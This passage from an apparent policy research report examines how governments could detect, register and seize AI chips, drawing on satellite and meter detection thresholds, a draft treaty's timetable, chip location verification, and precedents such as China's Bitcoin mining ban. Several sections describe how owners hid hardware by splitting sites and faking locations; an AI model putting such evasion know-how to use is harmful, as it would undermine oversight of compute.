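The survey leaves out most of the missing half by design. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the threshold for inclusion at roughly 100 megawatts at full build-out, with a lower one outside the United States, and the survey mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 100 megawatts supports about 83,000 H100-equivalents. This report counts a site an eighth of that size as a large data center, so the survey omits many sites that could be identified by satellite.

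A state would have many more sources of information than a small nonprofit that buys satellite images one at a time, paying hundreds or thousands of dollars for each recent, sharp one. It has its own satellites, and on its own territory it can require utilities, planning offices and chip owners to hand over records. The survey's share of the world total also tripled in 13 months, even though that total was growing fast. The sites it added were probably never hard to see, but nobody had looked for them. The 46% is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined government could locate.

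### Where a site stops standing out

An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). One H100-equivalent at the Omaha rate draws about the same. In the table below, the hospital, supermarket and restaurant are only rough comparisons, and the gaming PC figure assumes a heavy load.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Similar load | What shows from outside |
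|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 100,000 homes, or a seventh of San Diego | Substation, rows of generators, large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | A small town | Cooling towers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | A large hospital | Chillers like those on many other buildings |
| 100 | 120 kW | A supermarket | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 19 kW | A restaurant | Nothing in a picture, but a steady load on the meter |
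| One gaming PC | 0.5 kW | A third of a hair dryer | Nothing |

Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40% to these figures at a large site, and often more at a small one.

The biggest change in what a satellite can see comes between sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents and sites with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that tall cooling towers on the ground make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs them but fits into about 2,000 square meters, which makes it look unusual, because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices also use. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container with packaged air conditioning, a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

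A small experiment supports this. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a state can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively trying to conceal it.

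### What the electricity meters add

Meters can reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can. Parshall looks at sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would let someone keep unregistered. In practice they draw about 16 kilowatts, less than in the table because servers rarely reach their full rating. Cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, more than 20 times what an average home uses, so the cluster would be obvious on a household meter.

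High power use alone isn't enough to identify a cluster among businesses, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is typically about half of their peak, while a cluster in constant use stays near its peak all day. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. If that rate held for all 492,000 US buildings of that size, about 3,700 would need a visit. A national model of the building stock gives only about eight such buildings. The sample isn't representative and the model may miss unusual buildings, but even 3,700 visits would be feasible, since US workplace safety inspectors make around 30,000 a year.

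Utilities have found loads like these before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on the meters below, traced the differences, and cut the theft by more than 80%. This is strong evidence that a utility can trace a load of 26 kilowatts if the power is stolen. A paying customer's power is metered, so the utility would have to identify that customer by their pattern of use. Sacramento's utility did something closer to this when it gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and other utilities have caught illegal cryptocurrency miners in similar ways.

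The results for businesses assume that the operator doesn't try to avoid notice and that the searcher can get the data. A consolidator could order its own utilities to cooperate, but it would need espionage to get data from a rival's territory, and Wasil and colleagues think that coarse energy data might reveal only large sites. Even in the consolidator's own territory, the law may limit searches, because US courts protect households from them more strongly than they protect businesses.

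Electricity meters are little help with consumer devices. A gaming PC at full load adds less than half of an average household's use, about as much as a small electric heater, and many homes' use varies by more than that from hour to hour. Ten gaming PCs running day and night would exceed Sacramento's old limit, but most owners have only one.

### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should track AI chips instead of searching for the buildings that hold them. A state that needed 100,000 H100s for a training run that broke an agreement could split the run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, at the same 1.2 kilowatts per chip as in Omaha, and around 500 data centers in the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. AI chips aren't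 physically very distinct from other computer hardware, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the differences in cooling.

They also point out that a search for data centers would mostly find ones not used for AI. In 2024, more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks that no state wants a rival to inspect. But AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so monitors could track new chips from production onward through sales records and reporting requirements.

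Epoch AI is more optimistic about searching for buildings because the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating are hard to hide. The two positions are compatible because they concern sites of different sizes. The chillers belong to sites that use hundreds of megawatts, or even a gigawatt or more. One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. A 6-megawatt site is below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Neither argument helps much with sites between 10 and 100 megawatts. Satellites can probably detect these sites, but the public survey mostly leaves them out.

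Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both, but say that watching data centers may be enough when a government is regulating companies at home. A consolidator that controlled the United States would be close to that situation for most of the world's compute. It would have more trouble finding chips already sold to small owners. Tracking production doesn't help with those, so it would need meter data or inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, including 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Visiting every data center above 0.1 megawatts would take a lot of work but would be possible if the countries they are in allowed it.

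More efficient chips will make the search harder. The satellite threshold depends on heat, so it stays at about 10 megawatts while the compute that fits under it grows. At the average Omaha rate, 10 megawatts supports about 8,000 H100-equivalents. At the third building's rate of 0.7 kilowatts each, it would support 14,000. If the chips Epoch AI projects for the fifth building arrive in 2028 as expected, each H100-equivalent will need about 0.2 kilowatts, and a site small enough to escape Clymer's program could hold 50,000.

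## Written plans for finding and collecting AI chips

Satellite images and meter readings can help a government find AI chips, but to collect them it also needs laws, inspectors, trucks and a schedule. The most detailed public plan for doing this is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each state would collect the chips on its own territory while others checked its work.

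### The line at 16 chips

The treaty would require every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one task over any network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would be covered if they were in the same building.

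The number 16 follows from two limits on training. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the treaty would ban runs above 10^24. At half of an H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, sixteen of them would perform

$$16 \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \approx 1.58 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP would take about 7.3 days. The banned amount is a hundred times larger and would take 731 days of continuous computing.

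The line also reflects who owns chips and how easily a government can find them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals have that many. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A line at 16 is well within that difficult range, though they would let the treaty's technical body lower it to about eight if necessary.

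All of this assumes the training methods of 2025. The proposal uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could do what 432 do now, and the threshold would have to drop to about 0.6 H100-equivalents, the compute of one or two top gaming cards, to give the same protection. The treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training, including methods for training across many small sites.

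### Which tools work at which size

An appendix to the treaty rates eleven methods by how useful they would be to a government searching its own territory.

| Method | 10,000 and above | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sales and supply records | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
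| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Power monitoring | Partial | None | None | None |
| Paid storage or purchase | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Black market monitoring | None | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Sting operations | None | None | Strong | Strong |
| Tracking through firmware | None | None | Partial | Partial |
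| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The sizes are in H100-equivalents. "None" often means the method isn't needed. For example, a building with 100,000 chips can be found without a sting operation. At small sizes, the methods depend much more on people. Owners report their chips or accept money for them, and undercover officers pose as buyers and sellers to catch some of those who don't. Mandatory reporting is the only method with a strong rating at every size, but an owner who wants to hide a cluster can choose not to report it.

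The table's rating for power monitoring looks too low. Scher and colleagues were thinking mainly of sites that need their own transmission lines, and they suggest visiting aluminum smelters to check that none has been turned into a data center. Parshall's later work on electricity meters suggests that a utility could spot even 16 H100s in a house. Chips in businesses would be harder to spot, but a government with access to meter data would have a better chance of finding small clusters than the rating implies.

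A second set of ratings covers states checking on each other. Whistleblowers become a strong source at every size, because they can report what foreign inspectors can't see. This set no longer includes sting operations, since running one in another country would violate that country's sovereignty. Neither set includes a method for finding a single chip.

### The timetable

The appendix starts with the largest clusters. The deadlines and training times in the table below come from the treaty, and the last two columns are illustrative.

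| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of clusters registered | Share of their compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 1% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 5% | 91% |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 28% | 97% |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 100% | 100% |
| Single chips | Never | 32 years | | |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned training run if it started on day 1. The deadlines work less well for clusters whose size falls between the thresholds. A cluster of 900 H100-equivalents could finish such a run in 13 days, but its owner has until day 100 to register it. If it stayed hidden that long, it could finish seven runs.

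Most of the compute comes under control long before most of the clusters do, because Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so there are many small clusters and a few enormous ones. If sizes run from $m$ to $M$, the share of compute in clusters larger than $x$ is

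$$\frac{M^{1-\alpha} - x^{1-\alpha}}{M^{1-\alpha} - m^{1-\alpha}}$$

The illustration uses $\alpha = 0.7$, $m = 16$ and $M = 1{,}000{,}000$. With these values, clusters below 10,000 hold 22% of the compute, which is within the 10–25% that seemed plausible for the middle tier.

If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, the clusters not yet registered on day 100 would hold the last few percent, about 1.4 million, which is more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. They would be in about 37,000 places, with an average of 38 in each. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because Scher and colleagues fitted their distribution to Epoch AI's incomplete dataset of AI supercomputers, which is most likely to miss clusters of 16 to 100.

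Most of the work needed to register every cluster above 10,000 on day 1 would be done earlier. States would already be tracking clusters above 1,000, building facilities for relocated chips and training staff. On day 1, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. A consolidator without this preparation would need longer. Scher and colleagues think locating the large data centers would take days or weeks, and moving chips could take longer.

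The treaty and its appendix set different deadlines for small clusters. The treaty gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100. The longer period is more realistic, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staged deadlines could give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### Where gaming cards fall

The treaty defines AI chips broadly enough to include a powerful gaming card, though it leaves the exact boundary to a later annex. Even if a gaming card counts as an AI chip, one card would be far below the treaty's threshold, which depends on how many chips are kept together.

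Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025, performs up to about 419 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second and has 32 gigabytes of memory. By speed, the number of cards that equals 16 H100s is

$$\frac{16 \times 989}{419} \approx 38$$

Measured by memory, the number of cards is 1,280 ÷ 32 = 40. The card runs at half speed when it adds up results at higher precision, as training software commonly does, and at that speed the number is 76. The treaty uses a chip's top speed, so the 38th card would put the owner just over the limit.

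At the launch price of about $2,000 each, 38 cards cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s. The claim that few individuals can afford to exceed the threshold is therefore weaker for gaming cards, although the owner would also need computers to put them in and about 22 kilowatts of power. Gaming cards are harder to use together for training than H100s because the links between them are slower.

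The memory limit could apply to people who have nothing to do with AI. If ordinary gaming cards counted as AI chips, 161 cards with 8 gigabytes each would exceed the 1,280-gigabyte limit, and a large gaming café could have that many in one room. The annex would have to exempt such places, or it would cover many harmless clusters.

The plan is deliberately lenient on home hardware. States would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent (about three RTX 5090s), but nobody would collect cards that people already own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try. The plan therefore leaves all consumer hardware in place, except for large collections of cards. By the earlier estimates, that is about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of gaming hardware with enough memory to be useful.

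### Taking the chips and paying for them

Most of the chips would stay where they are. A large data center could keep operating under private ownership once it had cameras, seals and inspectors. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, but their owners could keep legal title and use the chips over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips outright or attract owners with cheap electricity. They would pay a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

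For U.S. owners who refuse, Scher and colleagues point to the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, under which the government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government must pay for movable goods, such as the raisins in that case, as well as land. But the clause doesn't give the president power to seize property. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress. To seize the chips, a president would probably need a new law or an existing one that courts agreed covered them.

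Compulsory purchase of 50 million H100-equivalents would cost about $750 billion at the B200's 2025 price of roughly $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Buying only the clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $70 billion, under the same illustrative distribution. Used chips should be cheaper, but a government would still save a lot by leaving the large data centers in private hands and controlling how they are used.

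Under the treaty, inspectors could slow the links between chips to prevent large training runs, or have the chips switched off if monitoring failed. Scher and colleagues also mention remote kill switches and chips that need regular permission from several governments to keep working. A consolidator could use the same equipment without the other governments' involvement.

### Asking a chip where it is

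A government would have less searching to do if chips reported their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip answers messages from servers around the world and the servers time the replies. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a reply takes $t$ seconds for the round trip, the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}$$

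A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it, so it can't be in Beijing. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine near the server and send the chip elsewhere, so the method needs chips that resist tampering. The method also gives only the general area of a chip's location. It could show that a chip had left Malaysia, but not which building in Shenzhen it was in, so a consolidator would still have to search.

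Chips already in use are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues would add tracking through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, and bundle it with security patches to encourage owners to install it, though owners could still refuse. Drawing on a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, they expect secure mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two, but only if someone was already tracking the chips.

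US law is moving toward location checks for exported AI chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the Chip Security Act would require companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. Later versions were looser. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also allow periodic audits, or certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

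The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that existing technology can be adapted for chips, though GeoComply sells location checks and has an interest in saying so. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software for monitoring a data center's chips, but customers would choose whether to install it.

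By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). House Republicans then published the defense bill's text. Its limits on sales include a rule that shipments of certain chips to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, according to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). As of December 9, the bill was not yet law.

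The Chip Security Act would do little to help someone seize most of the world's compute. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad but exempts chips that stay in the United States, where almost three-quarters of new AI compute ends up. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that the department could choose audits over location signals, and that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move or borrow chips beforehand.

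### Would the plan work?

Nobody has tried to collect AI chips on this scale. The treaty cites precedents such as the 97 chemical weapons plants that states declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues note that precedents show a mechanism can be set up, not that it will be effective. Inspectors looking for chips would also have far more sites to visit, and what they were looking for would fit in a van. The illustrative distribution gives about 2,800 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and some 50,000 above 16.

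The plan depends even more on willing governments. A state that suspected another of hiding chips could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Even without a veto, each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

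Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might not give enough assurance if a state deliberately undermined its own search for chips. They answer that the United States and China would also spy on each other and protect whistleblowers, and that a large secret project would involve too many people to stay hidden. As a last resort, the treaty permits sabotage, seizure of clusters and military strikes. This response is more convincing for a site with 10,000 chips than for a few hundred chips in a military building. Scher and colleagues also think governments would cooperate once they understood the risk of extinction, but concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025.

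A single state could carry out only the domestic half of the plan. Suppose the United States holds 75% of 50 million H100-equivalents and registers 97% of its own by day 100. It would miss about 1 million at home and 12.5 million abroad. Finding every hidden cluster in America would matter much less than controlling foreign data centers, some of which belong to American companies. But the United States wouldn't have to prove anything to a rival, which is the hardest part of the treaty.

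One objection is that tracking down old chips is pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only about 15% of the total in two years, even if they all still work. Monitoring factories is also easier than searching buildings. Scher and colleagues reply that absolute numbers matter more than shares. This is a good answer for a treaty that aims to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, but a weaker one for a consolidator that only wants far more compute than anyone else. If the consolidator controlled the factories, it could get about 85% of the world's compute within two years without finding any old chips.

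## Past seizures of computers and household equipment

No government has yet tried to round up AI chips, so the nearest evidence comes from searches for other equipment, such as Bitcoin mining machines, wartime radios and criminals' servers. These cases are too few to give a success rate for seizing AI compute. Their records also leave out equipment that nobody found, and none of the governments involved wanted to own every machine of the kind it was looking for. The cases do show how owners reacted to searches and which sizes of site survived.

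### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a guessing contest between computers, most of them built only for mining. The winner of each round receives new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is called the hashrate, and an exahash is 10^18 guesses. China's share of the world's hashrate peaked at around 65% to 75%, according to CNBC. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that this share was already dropping sharply before the government shut the industry down in mid-2021.

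The figures below come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which tracks mining by country. The network totals are derived from its figures for individual countries.

| Month | Whole network (exahashes per second) | China's recorded share | China's recorded hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22.3% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21.1% | 40 |

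The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone built that much hidden capacity in a month. Its index relies on the apparent locations of miners, as reported by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A miner can fake a location by routing traffic through another country. The center thinks that many Chinese miners probably kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. The recorded zero was therefore mostly a measurement error. The figure of about a fifth has better support, because CNBC's industry sources estimated "as much as 20%" five months before the center published its data.

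Shares of a changing total can mislead, so it helps to compare absolute hashrates. The whole network ran at about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. If China had between half and 65% of that, its hashrate a year later was 40% to 55% of its January 2021 level. That is a poor result for a ban by a state with so much control over its power and telephone companies. The ban still has not ended mining in China. GulfBase (2025), carrying a Reuters report, puts China's share at 14% of a much larger network at the end of October 2025, and Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025) cites another estimate of 15% to 20%.

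Much of the rest went abroad. According to Rauchs, the American share of mining rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2% to 18.1%. China was willing to let the machines leave because it wanted to end mining on its territory and had no use for the hardware. A consolidator would have to close its borders first, or the richest owners would take the best equipment abroad.

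### The mines that survived

The largest Chinese miners had foreign contacts and left early. Medium-sized ones did worst, an expert told CNBC, because they couldn't sell their machines and their power use was easy to spot. Those who stayed in business split up their equipment. One veteran miner said his friends in China now ran their machines in blocks of 20 megawatts or less, and another miner said anything above one megawatt at one location counted as sizable.

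That second miner, whom CNBC calls Ben, had about 6,000 machines. He had spread a thousand of them around the country, plugged into industrial power lines wherever friends would let him. The other 5,000 ran on hydropower, off the public grid, at two sites in Sichuan of 12 and 8 megawatts. China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, watches for signs of mining, and an official eventually called the power plant to ask about suspicious activity. The plant's owner covered for Ben, who shut down for a few days, disguised his network traffic better and started again. In terms of the seizable-share formula, the state had more or less located the hardware but failed to seize it.

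A good mining machine in January 2022 made about 100 trillion guesses per second and drew about 3.3 kilowatts. At that rate, the hidden equipment behind China's 40 exahashes per second would have been roughly 400,000 machines drawing 1.3 gigawatts, and more if many of them were older models. The same power would supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the Omaha data center's rate of 1.2 kilowatts each. It would fill 65 sites of 20 megawatts, each with roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,300 sites of one megawatt, each with roughly 800. Some of the larger sites would be above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so a site that is visible from above won't necessarily be shut down.

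The state could also find much smaller operations. In October 2021, Jiangsu province announced that it had traced more than 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). That is an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, about what five gaming PCs use under load. Many small miners, some of them at home, used graphics cards to mine ether and other currencies. About 21% of the addresses were inside government agencies, public schools and public enterprises. A consolidator's employees might likewise hide hardware from it.

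Counting addresses understates the number of machines. A miner named Ben had help from his mining pool in making a site with thousands of machines look like it had five, few enough for an ordinary household. Other miners made deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity, and some ran their machines only part of the week.

Mining is easier to scatter than most AI work because each machine makes its own guesses and exchanges very little data. A mine split across twenty villages earns as much as before but costs more to run. Splitting an AI cluster the same way would cripple training, though each part could still run smaller models. But miners have to stay in contact with a pool to get paid, and Jiangsu's search apparently exploited that contact. People in the same building as a hidden AI cluster could use it without sending anything over the internet.

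### Malaysia's search through the meters

Malaysia searches for cryptocurrency mines that steal electricity. Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 of them between 2020 and August 2025. The utility put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. It monitors smart meters and keeps a database of suspects, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) counts 629 arrests and more than 75,000 machines seized in raids since 2022.

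The periods don't quite match, but these figures suggest five or six machines per site, together drawing perhaps 18 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft treaty, draw about the same before cooling. Malaysia has traced stolen power to thousands of these sites, which shows, as British Columbia's search for cannabis growers did, that a utility can find sites near that threshold.

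Malaysia hasn't found all of its illegal bitcoin mining machines. In May 2026, a deputy minister still put the losses from stolen electricity at about 700 million ringgit a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), compared with an average of about 800 million from 2020 to August 2025. If the stolen power is worth 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, roughly the normal Malaysian price, 700 million ringgit would run about 54,000 machines all year. Police have been seizing about 17,000 a year, a third of that number, and miners seem to replace most of what they lose.

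Illegal miners can replace seized machines because the machines are sold openly and soon pay for themselves when the power is free. AI chips would be harder to replace if the consolidator controlled the factories, so repeated raids could wear down a hidden stock. When Angola raided 25 mining centers in 2025, it planned to use the confiscated equipment, including 45 illicit power stations, to improve the electricity supply in vulnerable areas, according to Interpol's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions*. The consolidator would have more reason to keep seized AI chips than a government has to keep mining machines, because the chips would add to its own compute and mining machines can do little except mine.

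### Radios in the occupied Netherlands

Gaming cards are spread across far more locations than the machines in any mining operation, so a closer precedent for collecting them is Germany's order in May 1943 that the Dutch hand in their radios. Many used them to listen to Radio Oranje, which broadcast from London. Germany had tried to jam the broadcasts, with little effect. Selling radios had been illegal since December 1941.

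The Germans obtained 840,000 of the 1.2 million radio sets, or 70%, according to *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a short account of the confiscation. *Blessed Radio*, on tweedewereldoorlog.nl, gives a figure of about 800,000, or 67%. Anyone caught with a radio after that risked a heavy fine or even death, according to the Crypto Museum. Even so, around a third of the known sets stayed hidden, in closets and under floorboards. If the 1.2 million excludes sets the authorities had never heard about, the hidden share was higher.

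In a diary entry from June 4, 1943, in *Typiste, 28 jaar*, a 28-year-old typist in Amsterdam calls people weaklings for obeying the order to surrender their radios. She thinks the Germans have too much to sort through to check everyone, so her household will hand in nothing, not even an old set, unless inspections turn out to be strict. She also mentions newspaper warnings against trading in old radios and reminders that the sets handed in must work. Presumably some people were buying junk to hand in while they kept a good radio at home. According to the Crypto Museum, people often did keep one back.

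The hypothetical example at the start of this report gave a consolidator only 10% of consumer devices. The Dutch figure suggests that a frightening enough order could collect most of them without a search of every home. A 70% success rate would leave 1.1 million of the 3.8 million H100-equivalents of gaming hardware with enough memory to be useful in private hands, spread over tens of millions of homes. The share of compute left would probably be larger than the share of cards left, because people would surrender their old cards first, and gaming cards differ in speed much more than radios differ in reception.

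A radio needed only a wall socket, and it was useful even for a few minutes a day. Similarly, one gaming card can run a small model if its owner has already saved the model and the software, but a large model would need many cards. Dutch people could also replace seized radios, because Philips employees and amateurs secretly built small receivers and hid them in cigar boxes, biscuit tins and picture frames. Owners of seized graphics cards could not do the same, because nobody can build a modern graphics chip at home.

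The Dutch had reason to resist because they opposed a foreign occupier and wanted news of the war. Most owners of gaming cards have no comparable reason to risk prison, and many would probably sell for a fair price. They might behave more like the typist if they came to see their cards as their only access to AI that the state didn't control.

### Raids on servers

Police seize servers from data centers fairly often, and the seizures seem to be quick. On November 12, 2025, Dutch police seized about 250 physical servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer from a company suspected of providing hosting to criminals. According to Privacy-Web, the seizure also took thousands of virtual servers offline, which customers rent as if they were separate computers.

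In a larger raid on May 18, 2026, the Dutch financial crime agency searched three businesses and two data centers and took more than 800 servers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). It arrested two men suspected of helping companies under European Union sanctions, whose networks Russia had allegedly used for cyberattacks. The hosting company told customers that their data was permanently lost. If each server had contained eight H100s, the raid would have captured more than 6,400 H100-equivalents, a sizable cluster in the middle tier.

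Getting to that point took a year. News of the sanctions leaked almost two weeks before the European Union announced them in May 2025, and in that time the network passed to a new Dutch company. One of the arrested men denies that the transfer was meant to avoid sanctions and says it happened earlier. Either way, a change of owner on paper kept the servers running until 2026, even though they were in ordinary commercial data centers in a country with capable police. A consolidator that targeted named companies instead of buildings could have the same problem.

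Seizures of AI servers are smaller. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 at Kuala Lumpur's airport because they lacked permits, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The servers were worth nearly 53 million ringgit and, at the usual eight chips each, would hold 576 chips.

### Drone strikes on data centers

Police raids work only where the police have authority. In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to stop intruders, but these offered no protection against drones.

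The damage was worse than it first appeared. A day after announcing the damage, Amazon said recovery in the Emirates was making progress. Six months later, it said it could not restart one site in the Emirates or several in Bahrain, where it has three, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It was still working on two others. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline.

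So a country that has no hope of seizing a rival's data centers may still be able to disable them cheaply. But the strikes harmed Amazon's customers less than its buildings, because most customers using the Emirates sites were able to resume work in other regions from backups or data they could still reach. AI models can move in the same way if a copy survives and there are spare chips elsewhere. Amazon's customers could move to dozens of regions worldwide, but after a successful consolidation, most of the spare chips would belong to the consolidator.

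These were general cloud sites, and Amazon hasn't said how many AI chips it lost. Very large AI clusters might be more fragile, because all their chips depend on the same power and cooling equipment. Iran also struck only a few sites. Disabling the 60 or so largest AI data centers would take a much larger war, including attacks on the United States, where most of them are.

### Chips smuggled into China

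Smuggling indicates how well anyone keeps track of AI chips before a confiscation begins. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. It estimates the number in two ways. Court cases and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains give a median of about 530,000. A model of the market inside China, which multiplies the number of sellers by their likely sales, gives about 700,000.

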